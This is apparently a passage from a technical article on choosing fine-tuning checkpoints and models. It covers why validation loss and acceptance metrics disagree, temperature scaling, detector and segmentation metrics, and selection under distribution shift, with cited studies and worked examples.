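The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss in a fine-tuning run is often not the one with the best accuracy, recall or average precision. Validation data from the wrong conditions can cause this, as the next section explains. But the two measures can disagree even when the validation data match deployment exactly, because the loss depends on how confident the network is, while most acceptance metrics depend only on its answers or how it ranks them.

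### What a surrogate loss guarantees

Training cannot directly optimize accuracy, average precision or the overlap between masks, because these metrics change in jumps. Engineers therefore train on a smooth surrogate loss, such as cross-entropy, and hope that lowering it also improves the metric.

For classification, theory partly supports the hope that lowering the loss also lowers the error rate. Cross-entropy is Bayes-consistent, meaning that if a classifier's expected cross-entropy approaches the lowest value any function could reach, its error rate also approaches the lowest possible. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, points out that this guarantee assumes a search over practically all functions, whereas training searches only those that one network design can produce. The guarantee also holds only in the limit, so it does not apply to a network that has stopped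 short of the minimum.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, prove a guarantee that covers such networks. Let $\varepsilon(h)$ be a network's error rate and $R(h)$ its expected cross-entropy, and let stars mark the lowest values that the network design can reach. If the design can represent the best possible classifier, then

$$\varepsilon(h) - \varepsilon^* \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,\big(R(h) - R^*\big)}$$

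If it can't, the bound contains further terms.

The square root makes the guarantee weak. A loss only 0.005 above its minimum can come with an error rate ten percentage points above its minimum. For example, if 55% of a group of indistinguishable images show a pedestrian, the best output is 0.55, and the answer "pedestrian" is wrong 45% of the time. An output of 0.499 raises the expected loss by only 0.005, but it changes the answer to "no pedestrian", which is wrong 55% of the time. To guarantee an error rate within one percentage point of the minimum, the loss would have to be within 0.00005 of its minimum.

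The bound also applies to each network separately. It limits how high a checkpoint's error can be, but the checkpoint with the lower loss may still have the higher error.

Smoothness matters only during training. Choosing between saved checkpoints needs no gradient, so a team can rank them by the acceptance metric itself.

### Ten images and two checkpoints

Suppose a network decides whether an image shows a pedestrian, and a team compares two of its checkpoints on ten validation images.

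| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 0.7 on eight images, 0.3 on two | 0.999 on nine images, 0.001 on one |
| Accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Average loss | 0.526 | 0.692 |
| Average loss after rescaling the confidence | 0.500 | 0.325 |

Checkpoint B makes fewer mistakes than A but has a higher loss. Its average loss is almost the same as the $\ln 2 = 0.693$ of a network that outputs 0.5 for every image. One image contributes 6.91 of B's total loss of 6.92. If B had given the true class of that image a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.001, its average loss would be 0.461, lower than A's, and its accuracy would still be 90%.

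Neither checkpoint's confidence matches its accuracy. A is 70% confident and right 80% of the time, so it is underconfident. B is 99.9% confident and right 90% of the time, so it is overconfident. To see how much this adds to the loss, treat the ten images as a miniature of a large sample in which both answers are wrong equally often. Let $p$ be the confidence and $q$ the share of right answers. The average loss is $-q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$. Adding and subtracting the same expression with $q$ in place of $p$ splits it into two parts:

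$$\underbrace{q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}}_{\text{calibration error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\big(-q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)\big)}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

The calibration error is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise. The refinement error is the loss that would remain if the stated confidence were exactly right. It measures how well the outputs separate the classes, regardless of the stated confidence. A has a calibration error of 0.026 and a refinement error of 0.500, while B has 0.367 and 0.325. So B separates the classes much better, and its high loss comes from excessive confidence. A real network has many levels of confidence, and its loss splits in the same way once we average both errors over them.

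Temperature scaling removes much of the calibration error after training. It raises each class probability to a power $\beta$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_k' = \frac{p_k^{\,\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,\beta}}$$

The team chooses the inverse temperature $\beta$ that gives the lowest loss on held-out images. For A, the best $\beta$ is 1.64, which raises a confidence of 0.7 to 0.8. For B, it is 0.32, which lowers a confidence of 0.999 to 0.9. The most probable class stays the same in every image, so accuracy does not change.

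### Choosing by the loss after temperature scaling

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, argue that training should minimize only the refinement error. They prove that this error equals the lowest loss that any remapping of a network's outputs could reach, so calibration can be corrected after training. The refinement and calibration errors usually reach their minimums at different times. Once a network separates its training images well, further training makes it more confident. This confidence is too high on new images, so the calibration error grows while the refinement error may still be falling. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss then minimizes neither error.

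They propose applying temperature scaling to the validation outputs after every epoch, keeping the checkpoint with the lowest loss after scaling, and also scaling its outputs when it is used. A simple search finds $\beta$ with little computation because the loss has a single minimum in $\beta$. In their tests, fitting $\beta$ and computing the loss on the same validation examples worked as well as cross-validation, probably because fitting one number leaves little room for overfitting.

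Two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and WideResNet, were trained ten times each on three datasets of small images, with 10% of the training images held back for validation. The table gives average test results after temperature scaling for three ways of choosing the checkpoint.

| Network and data | Test loss: chosen by loss | By accuracy | By scaled loss | Test accuracy: chosen by loss | By accuracy | By scaled loss |
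|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 | 94.6% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 | 73.2% | 73.1% | 73.0% |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 | 96.9% | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 | 95.9% | 96.4% | 96.3% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 | 78.4% | 78.6% | 78.5% |
| WideResNet, house numbers | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 | 97.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% |

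Choosing checkpoints by the scaled loss instead of the plain loss lowered test loss by up to 4%. It raised accuracy by about half a point on CIFAR-10 and hardly changed it elsewhere. Choosing by accuracy gave accuracy within 0.1 points of the scaled loss's result, so the scaled loss is mainly useful to a team that needs good probabilities as well as right answers.

Berta and colleagues also tested the method on 196 tabular datasets with three kinds of model. The advantage was clear only on datasets with about 10,000 examples, including 1,600 for validation. Results on smaller datasets were too noisy to favour either criterion, so a team with 200 validation images can't count on a benefit.

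A simpler option is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label, summed over the classes. In the ten-image example it is 0.34 for A and 0.20 for B. B scores better without rescaling because a single confident mistake cannot add more than 2 to the total. Berta and colleagues suggest the Brier score for teams that do not want to fit a temperature after every epoch. On CIFAR-10 it did about as well as the scaled loss, but on CIFAR-100 it gave little or no improvement over the plain loss.

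Wrong labels widen the disagreement between loss and accuracy. If the one image that B gets "wrong" is mislabeled, B has classified every image correctly, and almost all of its loss comes from its confidence in the right answer for that image. In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on versions of CIFAR-10 in which about 0%, 17% and 40% of the labels were wrong. With more wrong labels, the test loss worsened much more sharply during training than the error rate did, and the two could be lowest at different epochs. Temperature scaling realigned the two curves. This matters for teams that train on automatic labels, as in the bicycle and bad-weather studies, if their validation labels come from the same source.

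Ranjan and colleagues recommend ranking checkpoints only after applying all the processing planned for the final network. On satellite images, they averaged the weights from successive epochs, combined several training runs and scaled the temperature. Test error was more than three points lower when they chose the epoch after these steps than when they chose it before them. A team that plans to average its old and fine-tuned weights should probably compare the averaged networks rather than the fine-tuned ones.

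Temperature scaling applies one temperature to every class, so it cannot correct a network that is underconfident on some classes and overconfident on others. Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, found this pattern after adapting CLIP by prompt tuning, which trains a few added text inputs and leaves the network's weights unchanged. With 16 training images per class, the adapted model was underconfident on the classes in the tuning data and overconfident on new classes. If the validation images show only the tuned classes, temperature scaling will raise confidence on all classes and worsen the calibration error on new ones.

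### Ranking finished runs and stopping unfinished ones

A validation criterion can be used to rank the checkpoints of a finished run or to end a run early, usually when the criterion has not improved for a set number of epochs, called the patience. Berta and colleagues always trained to the end and then picked an epoch, so their results concern ranking, although they call the method early stopping.

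Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, tested both uses. They trained small networks with one hidden layer on 26 tabular datasets, for up to 20,000 epochs, and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. They varied the training loss, the validation criterion and the final metric independently. For each run they calculated the relative shortfall, $(m^* - m)/m^*$, where $m$ is the test score of the chosen checkpoint and $m^*$ is the best test score of any checkpoint in the run.

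The next table gives the 95th percentile of the shortfall for networks trained with cross-entropy, so 95% of runs had a shortfall no larger than the value shown. Early stopping used a patience of 20 epochs.

| Data and final metric | Use of the criterion | Chosen by cross-entropy | Chosen by C-Loss | Chosen by the metric itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, accuracy | Ranking a finished run | 0.183 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
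| Images, accuracy | Early stopping | 0.183 | 0.016 | 0.030 |
| Tables, accuracy | Ranking a finished run | 0.125 | 0.193 | 0.104 |
| Tables, accuracy | Early stopping | 0.171 | 0.163 | 0.198 |
| Tables, macro F1 | Ranking a finished run | 0.312 | 0.218 | 0.171 |
| Tables, macro F1 | Early stopping | 0.335 | 0.387 | 0.434 |

On images, choosing a checkpoint by validation cross-entropy could substantially reduce accuracy. If the best checkpoint of a run had an accuracy of 80%, the relative shortfall of 0.183 from choosing by cross-entropy would mean deploying one with 65.4%. Choosing by accuracy, with a shortfall of 0.018, would mean deploying one with 78.6%. Early stopping did not change the shortfall for cross-entropy, perhaps because the loss reached its minimum early in the run.

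C-Loss, another surrogate, did as well as accuracy on images. It is defined as $1 - e^{-u^2/(2\sigma^2)}$, where $u$ is the gap between the target and the output. Apicella and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.5. Like the Brier score, C-Loss has an upper limit, so one confident mistake cannot dominate the average. Applied to the true-class probabilities in the ten-image example, it gives 0.26 for A and 0.09 for B. But on tabular data, C-Loss did worse than cross-entropy when the researchers ranked finished runs by accuracy.

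On tabular data, the metric was the best of these criteria for ranking finished runs but a poor signal for stopping. With macro F1, its shortfall rose from 0.171 when ranking to 0.434 when stopping, while that of cross-entropy rose only from 0.312 to 0.335. A metric can stay flat for many epochs while the network improves. The smallest datasets had about 135 validation examples, so accuracy could change only in steps of 0.7 percentage points, and the stopping rule did not count a tie as an improvement. A patience of 20 epochs is also very short for a run of up to 20,000. A longer patience would probably have narrowed the gap, but the study did not test other values.

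The most extreme failure came from image networks trained with C-Loss. Ranking finished runs by macro F1 gave a shortfall of 0.037, but using macro F1 to decide when to stop training gave a shortfall of 0.972, so in the worst runs training stopped when the network had less than 3% of the score it reached later.

Apicella and colleagues trained these networks from scratch and tested them without distribution shift. A fine-tuned network starts closer to a good solution and usually trains for fewer epochs, so its shortfalls may be smaller. The image results also rest on two datasets and one network design. In Berta and colleagues' experiments, the choice of criterion mattered much less, changing accuracy by at most half a point, but they reported averages rather than worst cases. They also used augmentation and weight decay, which probably limited overconfidence, whereas Apicella and colleagues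 used no augmentation on images.

### Detectors

A detector's loss is typically a weighted sum, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{box}}$, of a classification loss and a box-position loss. The weight $w$ affects which checkpoint has the lowest total. Suppose one checkpoint has a classification loss of 0.40 and a box loss of 0.30, and another has 0.35 and 0.33. With $w = 1$, the totals are 0.70 and 0.68, so the second checkpoint has the lower loss. With $w = 2$, they are 1.00 and 1.01, so the first does. The average precision of the two checkpoints does not depend on $w$.

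The sum also does not depend on which confidence belongs to which box. *A Ranking-based, Balanced Loss Function Unifying Classification and Localisation in Object Detection* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with ten candidate boxes, four of which lie on real objects. All three versions of the example have the same confidences, and the four good boxes have the same overlaps with their objects (0.95, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50), but in a different order. The cross-entropy is therefore 0.87 and the overlap-based box loss is 0.28 in every version. The table gives average precision at four matching thresholds.

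| Order of the overlaps, from most to least confident box | AP at 0.50 | AP at 0.65 | AP at 0.80 | AP at 0.95 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.80, 0.65, 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 0.80, 0.65, 0.50, 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| 0.50, 0.65, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

At a threshold of 0.95, only one box counts as correct. In the first row it is the most confident of the ten, so precision is 1 when the detector finds the object. In the other rows it is the least confident, so nine wrong boxes rank above it and precision is 1/10. At a threshold of 0.50, all four boxes count as correct, and the order of their overlaps makes no difference.

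Temperature scaling can't resolve this kind of disagreement because, with a single class, it changes the confidences but not their order, so AP stays the same. Oksuz and colleagues designed a training loss that accounts for both the ranking and the overlaps. It gives the three versions losses of 0.53, 0.69 and 0.89, in line with their mean AP. On COCO it raised AP by up to about 5 points over an earlier ranking loss that used only the confidences. *Bucketed Ranking-based Losses for Efficient Training of Object Detectors* (2024) continues this work, with the aim of reducing the computation needed to train with such losses. A team that only wants to choose a checkpoint can compute AP directly.

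The matching threshold can determine when a detector appears to have finished learning. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) describes a detector for British mammals. Its later epochs seem mainly to have made the boxes more precise, without large gains in finding the animals. More precise boxes raise mAP averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, but hardly change mAP at 0.5 alone. Such late epochs would be useful for a robot that has to grasp an object, but would make little difference when counting deer.

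Training software often has a default metric for choosing a checkpoint. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Scenario Industrial Defect Detection via Domain-Robust Training and Metric-Aligned Selection*, note that the score Ultralytics uses to pick a checkpoint depends mostly on mAP averaged over the strict thresholds. They were looking for defects on circuit boards, and the largest part of their final score measured screening, the ability to pass clean boards and reject defective ones. They replaced the default with a score weighted 30% on localization, 30% on classification and 40% on screening quality, which they estimated from precision and recall.

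Their validation results show how far localization and screening scores can diverge. The detector scored 0.819 for localization and 0.629 for screening after a 600-epoch schedule, and 0.826 and 0.543 after a 2,000-epoch schedule. A criterion based on localization would have favoured the longer run, although its overall score was lower (0.596 against 0.632). The evidence for the new criterion itself is less direct. The researchers averaged the weights of checkpoints around the criterion's peak, and omitting this step lowered the overall score from 0.632 to 0.614, but this comparison measures the effect of averaging rather than of replacing the default score.

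A team should check which score its software uses for early stopping. *Decoupling candidate dual AGN from chance superpositions in the GOTHIC survey* (2026) describes a detector for pairs of active galactic nuclei. Training was set to stop after 50 epochs without an improvement in mAP at a threshold of 0.5. That score peaked at epoch 212, but training ran until epoch 293. The paper attributes this to small fluctuations that reset the counter. However, if only a new best score reset the counter, training would have stopped at epoch 262, so the software may have been monitoring a different score.

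Sometimes checkpoints differ considerably in use but have similar loss and AP. In *Fracture Detection and Localisation in Wrist and Hand Radiographs*, Bagri, Venugopal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a detector pretrained on everyday photographs, combined it with a classifier that discards boxes around normal bone, and tested the combination on 203 X-rays with fractures and 100 without.

| Epoch | Validation loss | AP at 0.50 | Accuracy of the full system | Precision | Recall |
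|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.18 | 0.616 | 82.0% | 84.0% | 96.4% |
| 14 | 1.18 | 0.615 | 73.2% | 74.0% | 99.5% |
| 17 | 1.18 | 0.597 | 74.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |
| 19 | 1.17 | 0.599 | 78.6% | 76.6% | 96.9% |
| 22 | 1.18 | 0.599 | 73.6% | 74.4% | 99.0% |

The loss is practically the same for all five checkpoints. Epochs 11 and 14 also have almost the same AP, but their accuracy differs by nearly nine points, or about 27 X-rays. Most of the difference comes from false alarms, possibly because the full system ignored boxes with a confidence below 0.3. If one checkpoint gives all its boxes slightly higher confidence than another, more false alarms pass that cut-off, but AP stays the same because it depends only on how the boxes rank by confidence.

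A team should compare checkpoints using the confidence cut-off that suits each one best, rather than the same cut-off for all. Li, Wang and Wang did this for their circuit boards by trying a grid of confidence cut-offs and other output settings for each checkpoint.

### Segmentation

In segmentation, cross-entropy averages over pixels, while the usual metrics measure the overlap between the predicted mask and the true one. If $y$ is the set of pixels in the true mask and $\hat y$ the set in the predicted mask, the Dice score and the Jaccard index are

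$$D = \frac{2\,|y\cap\hat y|}{|y|+|\hat y|}, \qquad J = \frac{|y\cap\hat y|}{|y\cup\hat y|}$$

The Jaccard index is intersection over union applied to masks.

Suppose a pedestrian covers 100 of an image's 10,000 pixels. One network predicts an empty mask. Another marks all 100 pedestrian pixels correctly but also marks 100 background pixels as pedestrian. Both networks get 100 pixels wrong. If both assign a probability of 0.99 to the label they choose for each pixel, they have the same cross-entropy, 0.056. However, the Dice score is 0 for the first network and 0.67 for the second.

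Many teams give the rarer class more weight in the loss to counter this. Eelbode, Bertels and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization for Medical Image Segmentation*, prove that no fixed weighting makes the pixel-by-pixel score a good approximation of the Dice score. Suppose an image of a million pixels contains an object of 100 pixels, and a mask covers the object and 10,000 pixels of background. The mask is correct on all of the object and about 99% of the background, so any weighted average of the two accuracies is at least about 99%, but its Dice score is only 0.02. By contrast, the Dice score and the Jaccard index never differ by more than 0.17, and if one mask has a higher Dice score than another on the same image, it also has a higher Jaccard index.

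In experiments on six medical segmentation tasks, networks trained with losses that approximate the Dice score or the Jaccard index scored better on those metrics than networks trained with weighted or unweighted cross-entropy. These overlap losses did not differ significantly from one another. Training on a mismatched loss was common at the time. Eelbode and colleagues found it in 68 of 96 papers on learned segmentation at MICCAI 2018, a medical imaging conference.

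The total loss can also keep falling after training has stopped being useful. *Towards Generalizable Mapping of Hedges and Linear Woody Features* (2026) describes a network that learned to map hedges from artificial images. Its F1 score for hedges levelled off while the total loss continued to fall. The validation images were artificial too, so a lower loss on them did not show that the network would map real land better. The researchers therefore stopped training when the F1 score had not improved by at least 0.01 over two epochs. This happened after about six epochs, at a score of 0.995.

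### When the loss is the better guide

The acceptance metric can be too noisy to rank checkpoints on a small validation set. Suppose one checkpoint is right on 82% of images in the long run and another on 80%, and that one is right and the other wrong on 10% of images. In a validation set of 100 images, only about ten will distinguish the two. The worse checkpoint will score higher about 21% of the time, and the two will tie about 10% of the time. With 1,000 images, the worse one will score higher only about 2% of the time.

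The loss uses every image, including those on which both checkpoints give the same answer with different confidence, so it can reveal an improvement before any answer changes. This doesn't help when a few very confident mistakes dominate the average, as one did for checkpoint B. Listing the images with the highest losses takes a minute and shows whether this has happened. If so, the Brier score or the loss after temperature scaling is a better choice.

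Some metrics are noisy even when the validation set looks large. Pedestrian recall depends only on the images that contain pedestrians. If 1,000 validation images contain 20 pedestrians, each one changes recall by five points. With macro F1, a class with only three examples can determine which checkpoint ranks first. In these cases, the loss on the rare class, averaged over neighbouring epochs, is often a steadier guide than the metric.

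The loss is also the better guide when another part of the system uses the probabilities themselves. Suppose a car multiplies the camera network's odds of a pedestrian by a likelihood ratio from a radar, which is correct if the two sensors make independent errors. The radar receives an echo that is 50 times as likely with a pedestrian present as without one. On the image that B gets wrong, the camera network gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.001, or odds of 1 to 999. The combined odds are 50 to 999, a probability of 5%, and the car does not brake. After temperature scaling, the camera network's probability is 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, and the combined odds are 50 to 9, a probability of 85%.

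A team that will scale the outputs should therefore rank checkpoints by the loss after scaling, which favours B. If the system will use the outputs unscaled, the plain loss is the right measure, and it favours A despite A's lower accuracy. Choosing by accuracy is risky in both cases. In Berta and colleagues' tests on tabular data, it often led to a poor loss even after temperature scaling.

### Signals for stopping, ranking and accepting

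It is usually safest to train for a fixed number of epochs and save every checkpoint. This avoids ending the run on a flat stretch, and fine-tuning on a few hundred images is often quick enough to allow it. If training takes too long for this, a loss is generally a better stopping signal than a metric that moves in large steps. The patience should be longer than the flat stretches in earlier runs. The plain loss tends to reach its minimum before the scaled loss, so the scaled loss should allow longer training. However, neither Berta and colleagues nor Apicella and colleagues tested the scaled loss as a stopping rule.

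A team should rank the saved checkpoints by the acceptance metric on validation data, measuring each one at its own best cut-off and after all the processing it will have in use. If the leading checkpoints differ by no more than chance could produce, the scaled loss is a reasonable way to choose among them. For a detector, the team can also use AP at a stricter matching threshold. Apicella and colleagues leave such combinations of loss and metric to future work, so this advice rests on the reasons above rather than a direct test.

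The team should decide whether to put the network into service using only the acceptance metric, measured on data not used for these choices. The temperature and the confidence cut-off both come from the validation data, so the team has to fix them before that test. If the system relies on the probabilities, the test should also measure calibration, because a network can meet any accuracy requirement and still be as overconfident as checkpoint B.

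## Choosing a model when the validation data come from the old conditions

If the validation images come from the old conditions, a team can choose badly even when it ranks its candidates by the right metric. The candidates may be checkpoints from one training run, networks trained with different settings, or networks that differ only in their random seed. How to choose among them depends on whether the team has no data from the target conditions (as with a vehicle not yet on sale), unlabelled recordings, or a few labelled images.

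### When the source ranking carries over

A team without target data has to choose a model mostly by source scores. These often rank networks correctly even when they are much higher than target accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 classifiers and plotted their source accuracy against their target accuracy. They used the probit scale, on which 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. On many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a rising line. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in target performance that the line explains.

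| Source and target | Classifiers | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, and a new test set built in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10, and the same images in artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, and later years in the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, and new locations (pretrained networks) | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, and new locations (trained from scratch) | 63 | 0.536 |

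Longer training, different settings and more source data only moved a classifier along the line relating source and target scores. Where this relationship holds, the candidate with the best source score also has the best target score, so the team can choose a model without target data.

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Two classes form round clouds of points with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ is right with probability $\Phi(\theta^\top\mu/\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by $a$ and the spread by $g$, and also pushes the centres in a random direction. With many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the weights of any classifier trained beforehand, so the push hardly matters,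 and

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy}) \approx \frac{a}{g}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy})$$

If $a/g$ is 0.7, a source accuracy of 90% corresponds to 82% on the target, and 95% corresponds to 88%.

The argument fails if the shift affects something that the candidates treat differently. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, networks with 95% source accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. Hospitals stain tissue differently, and some networks may depend on colour more than others. Adding plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relation between source and target accuracy, to an $R^2$ of 0.44. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images, $R^2$ was 0.93.

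The relation between accuracy under the old conditions and accuracy under the new ones can differ between fine-tuned networks and networks trained from scratch. Both groups fell on the same line for satellite images but on different lines for wildlife camera images. The weight decay used in fine-tuning also changed the relation, and an adaptation team's candidate models often differ in settings like this.

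Better source performance can even go with worse target performance, as Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in some real datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. Similarly, the YOLOX detectors with higher in-domain scores tended to have lower coverage. In such cases, choosing by source score rules out the models that would perform best on the target.

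### Networks that tie on the source

A high correlation across thousands of classifiers, from very poor to excellent, is also little help in choosing among a few good ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied networks that differ as little as possible. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out source data but behave differently elsewhere.

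Fifty copies of a ResNet-50 were trained on ImageNet with different random seeds. Thirty copies of a larger network were also fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint, varying only the seed and how the initial weights were set. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. ObjectNet shows familiar objects in unusual settings, and the other shifted images have artificial corruptions at full strength.

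| Test images | 50 copies trained from scratch | 30 fine-tuned copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the copies' scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 2.4 points on pixelated images implies a difference of about 11 points between the best and worst of 50 copies. Accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict which copies would do well on corrupted images, and accuracy on one corruption did not predict accuracy on another.

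The same thing happened when D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, then tested them on a type of camera absent from training. The copies differed more on the new camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images from the new camera (287 against 3,712) could not easily explain all of the increase. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

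Underspecification differs from a shortcut that improves source accuracy. If surgeons' ink marks help to identify skin cancer in the source images, every well-trained network will tend to use them, and retraining with another seed won't help. With underspecification, several networks are equally accurate on the source data. One of them may already work well in the new conditions, and the team only lacks the data to identify it.

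### Holding out whole source domains

If the source data come from several cities or cameras, a team can imitate the shift to new conditions with leave-one-domain-out validation. The team trains on all the source domains except one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each domain. In ordinary validation, the held-out images come from the same domains as the training images.

The rule used to select a model can determine which adaptation method appears best. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine algorithms on seven datasets under three selection rules and found that plain training on the source data, carefully implemented, matched the state of the art. They argue that an algorithm for unseen domains is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in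 Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, report that one adaptation method scored between 54.7% and 72.6% on the same target, depending only on how they chose its settings, so a rival method at 65% could look much better or much worse.

Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested whether holding out whole domains leads to better model choices. In a first experiment, a rule that combined the average and worst scores across held-out domains gave no consistent gain over ordinary validation. Accuracy changed by −0.12 points on four styles of picture and −0.34 points on four kinds of product review.

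Zaveri then developed a second rule on two image benchmarks, VLCS and Office-Home. For each of their eight targets, he trained a partly frozen ResNet-18 with 64 combinations of settings, such as learning rate and weight decay, and measured all 64 on the target. The rule he arrived at has two steps:

1. Keep the 16 combinations with the best ordinary validation scores.
2. Among these, choose the one with the highest leave-one-domain-out average minus the standard deviation between domains.

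For example, a combination that scores 78, 80 and 82 on three held-out domains has an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 1.6. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average gives 78.4. A combination that scores 74, 82 and 90 has a higher average, 82, but a standard deviation of 6.5, which gives 75.5, so the rule selects the steadier first combination.

Zaveri finalized the rule before training or testing anything on two further benchmarks. TerraIncognita contains images from wildlife cameras at four locations, and SVIRO contains computer-generated images of the rear seats of ten car models. Each location or car model served once as the target, and he trained each chosen combination five times. The table gives the percentage-point change in balanced accuracy (the average recall over classes) compared with ordinary validation.

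| New targets | Better / worse | Average change | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita, 4 locations | 2 / 2 | +0.444 | +2.725 | −0.658 |
| SVIRO, 10 car models | 3 / 7 | −0.251 | +2.553 | −4.272 |
| Both, weighted equally | 5 / 9 | +0.097 | | |

The 95% interval for the overall change runs from −0.685 to +0.960, so the study did not confirm an improvement. In all 14 cases, the rule found a combination with a better leave-one-domain-out score than the one ordinary validation chose, but only five of these did better on the target. The extra step required 4,896 training runs on top of the 2,688 for ordinary validation.

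The interval includes a gain of almost a point and a loss of more than half a point, so this result does not show that the two rules are equally good. Zaveri tested one rule with one network design, short training and two new benchmarks, so it also does not show that holding out domains is useless in general. The result might differ with a rule that scores more steadily, or with benchmarks whose source domains differ in the same way as the target.

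The study also does not identify the cause. The known domains may have differed from one another in other ways than they differed from the target. Leave-one-domain-out validation also trains on less varied data than the final network gets (two domains instead of three on TerraIncognita), and settings that suit two domains may not suit three. Chance played a part too, since retraining with the same settings and a different seed typically changed accuracy by 2.3 points on TerraIncognita and 1.2 on SVIRO, far more than the average effect of the rule.

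Zaveri did not measure the other combinations on the 14 new targets, so the best possible gain there is unknown. On the eight development targets, the combination chosen by ordinary validation averaged 0.94 points below the best of the 64. The median combination was 2.8 to 9.5 points below the best, so ordinary validation had already achieved most of the available improvement.

### A procedure without target data

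Ordinary source validation is therefore a reasonable default. A team with several source domains can still use leave-one-domain-out scores to spot candidates that fail badly in one of them, but should hesitate to choose a candidate far down the ordinary validation ranking. Zaveri's rule lost all six times it chose a combination ranked 9th to 16th, but won five times and lost three when it chose one ranked 2nd to 8th. He found this pattern after the test, so it needs confirmation on new data.

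If several candidate models tie, the team can compare them on source images altered to resemble the expected conditions, such as darkened images for a night camera. The alteration has to match the real change closely, because D'Amour and colleagues found that good performance on one corruption did not carry over to another.

Properties of the trained network are not a dependable substitute for validation data from the new conditions. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues tested many such properties, including sharpness, which measures how much small changes to the weights raise the loss. Measures that were useful on clean images were not reliably useful on corrupted ones. The test also scored a small gap between training accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images as good, but a network that is poor on both can have a small gap.

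How well a choice based on source data works depends on how much the target overlaps with the source. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tuned models that predict quantities such as the strength of concrete. Improvements on source validation data correlated with improvements on new source data (a rank correlation of 0.33) and on overlapping targets (0.40). For targets outside the source conditions, the correlation was 0.04, and tuned models beat the default settings only 49% of the time. These were not perception networks, but the same problem applies to them because daytime images can't show which settings are best at night.

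### Weighting the source images

With unlabelled target images, a team can make the source validation set count as if it came from the target. Let $L(x)$ be a network's expected loss on input $x$. Under covariate shift, the right labels for $x$ stay the same, so $L(x)$ does too. If each source image gets the weight $w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, called the density ratio, the expected weighted loss on the source is

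$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_S}[w(x)L(x)] = \int \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,L(x)\,p_S(x)\,dx = \int L(x)\,p_T(x)\,dx = R_T$$

The source density cancels and leaves the target risk. This requires every kind of input in the target to also occur in the source.

Suppose 90% of the source images show daytime and 10% show night, while the target images are split evenly between the two. Each day image gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and each night image gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5.

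| | Error by day | Error at night | Source error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
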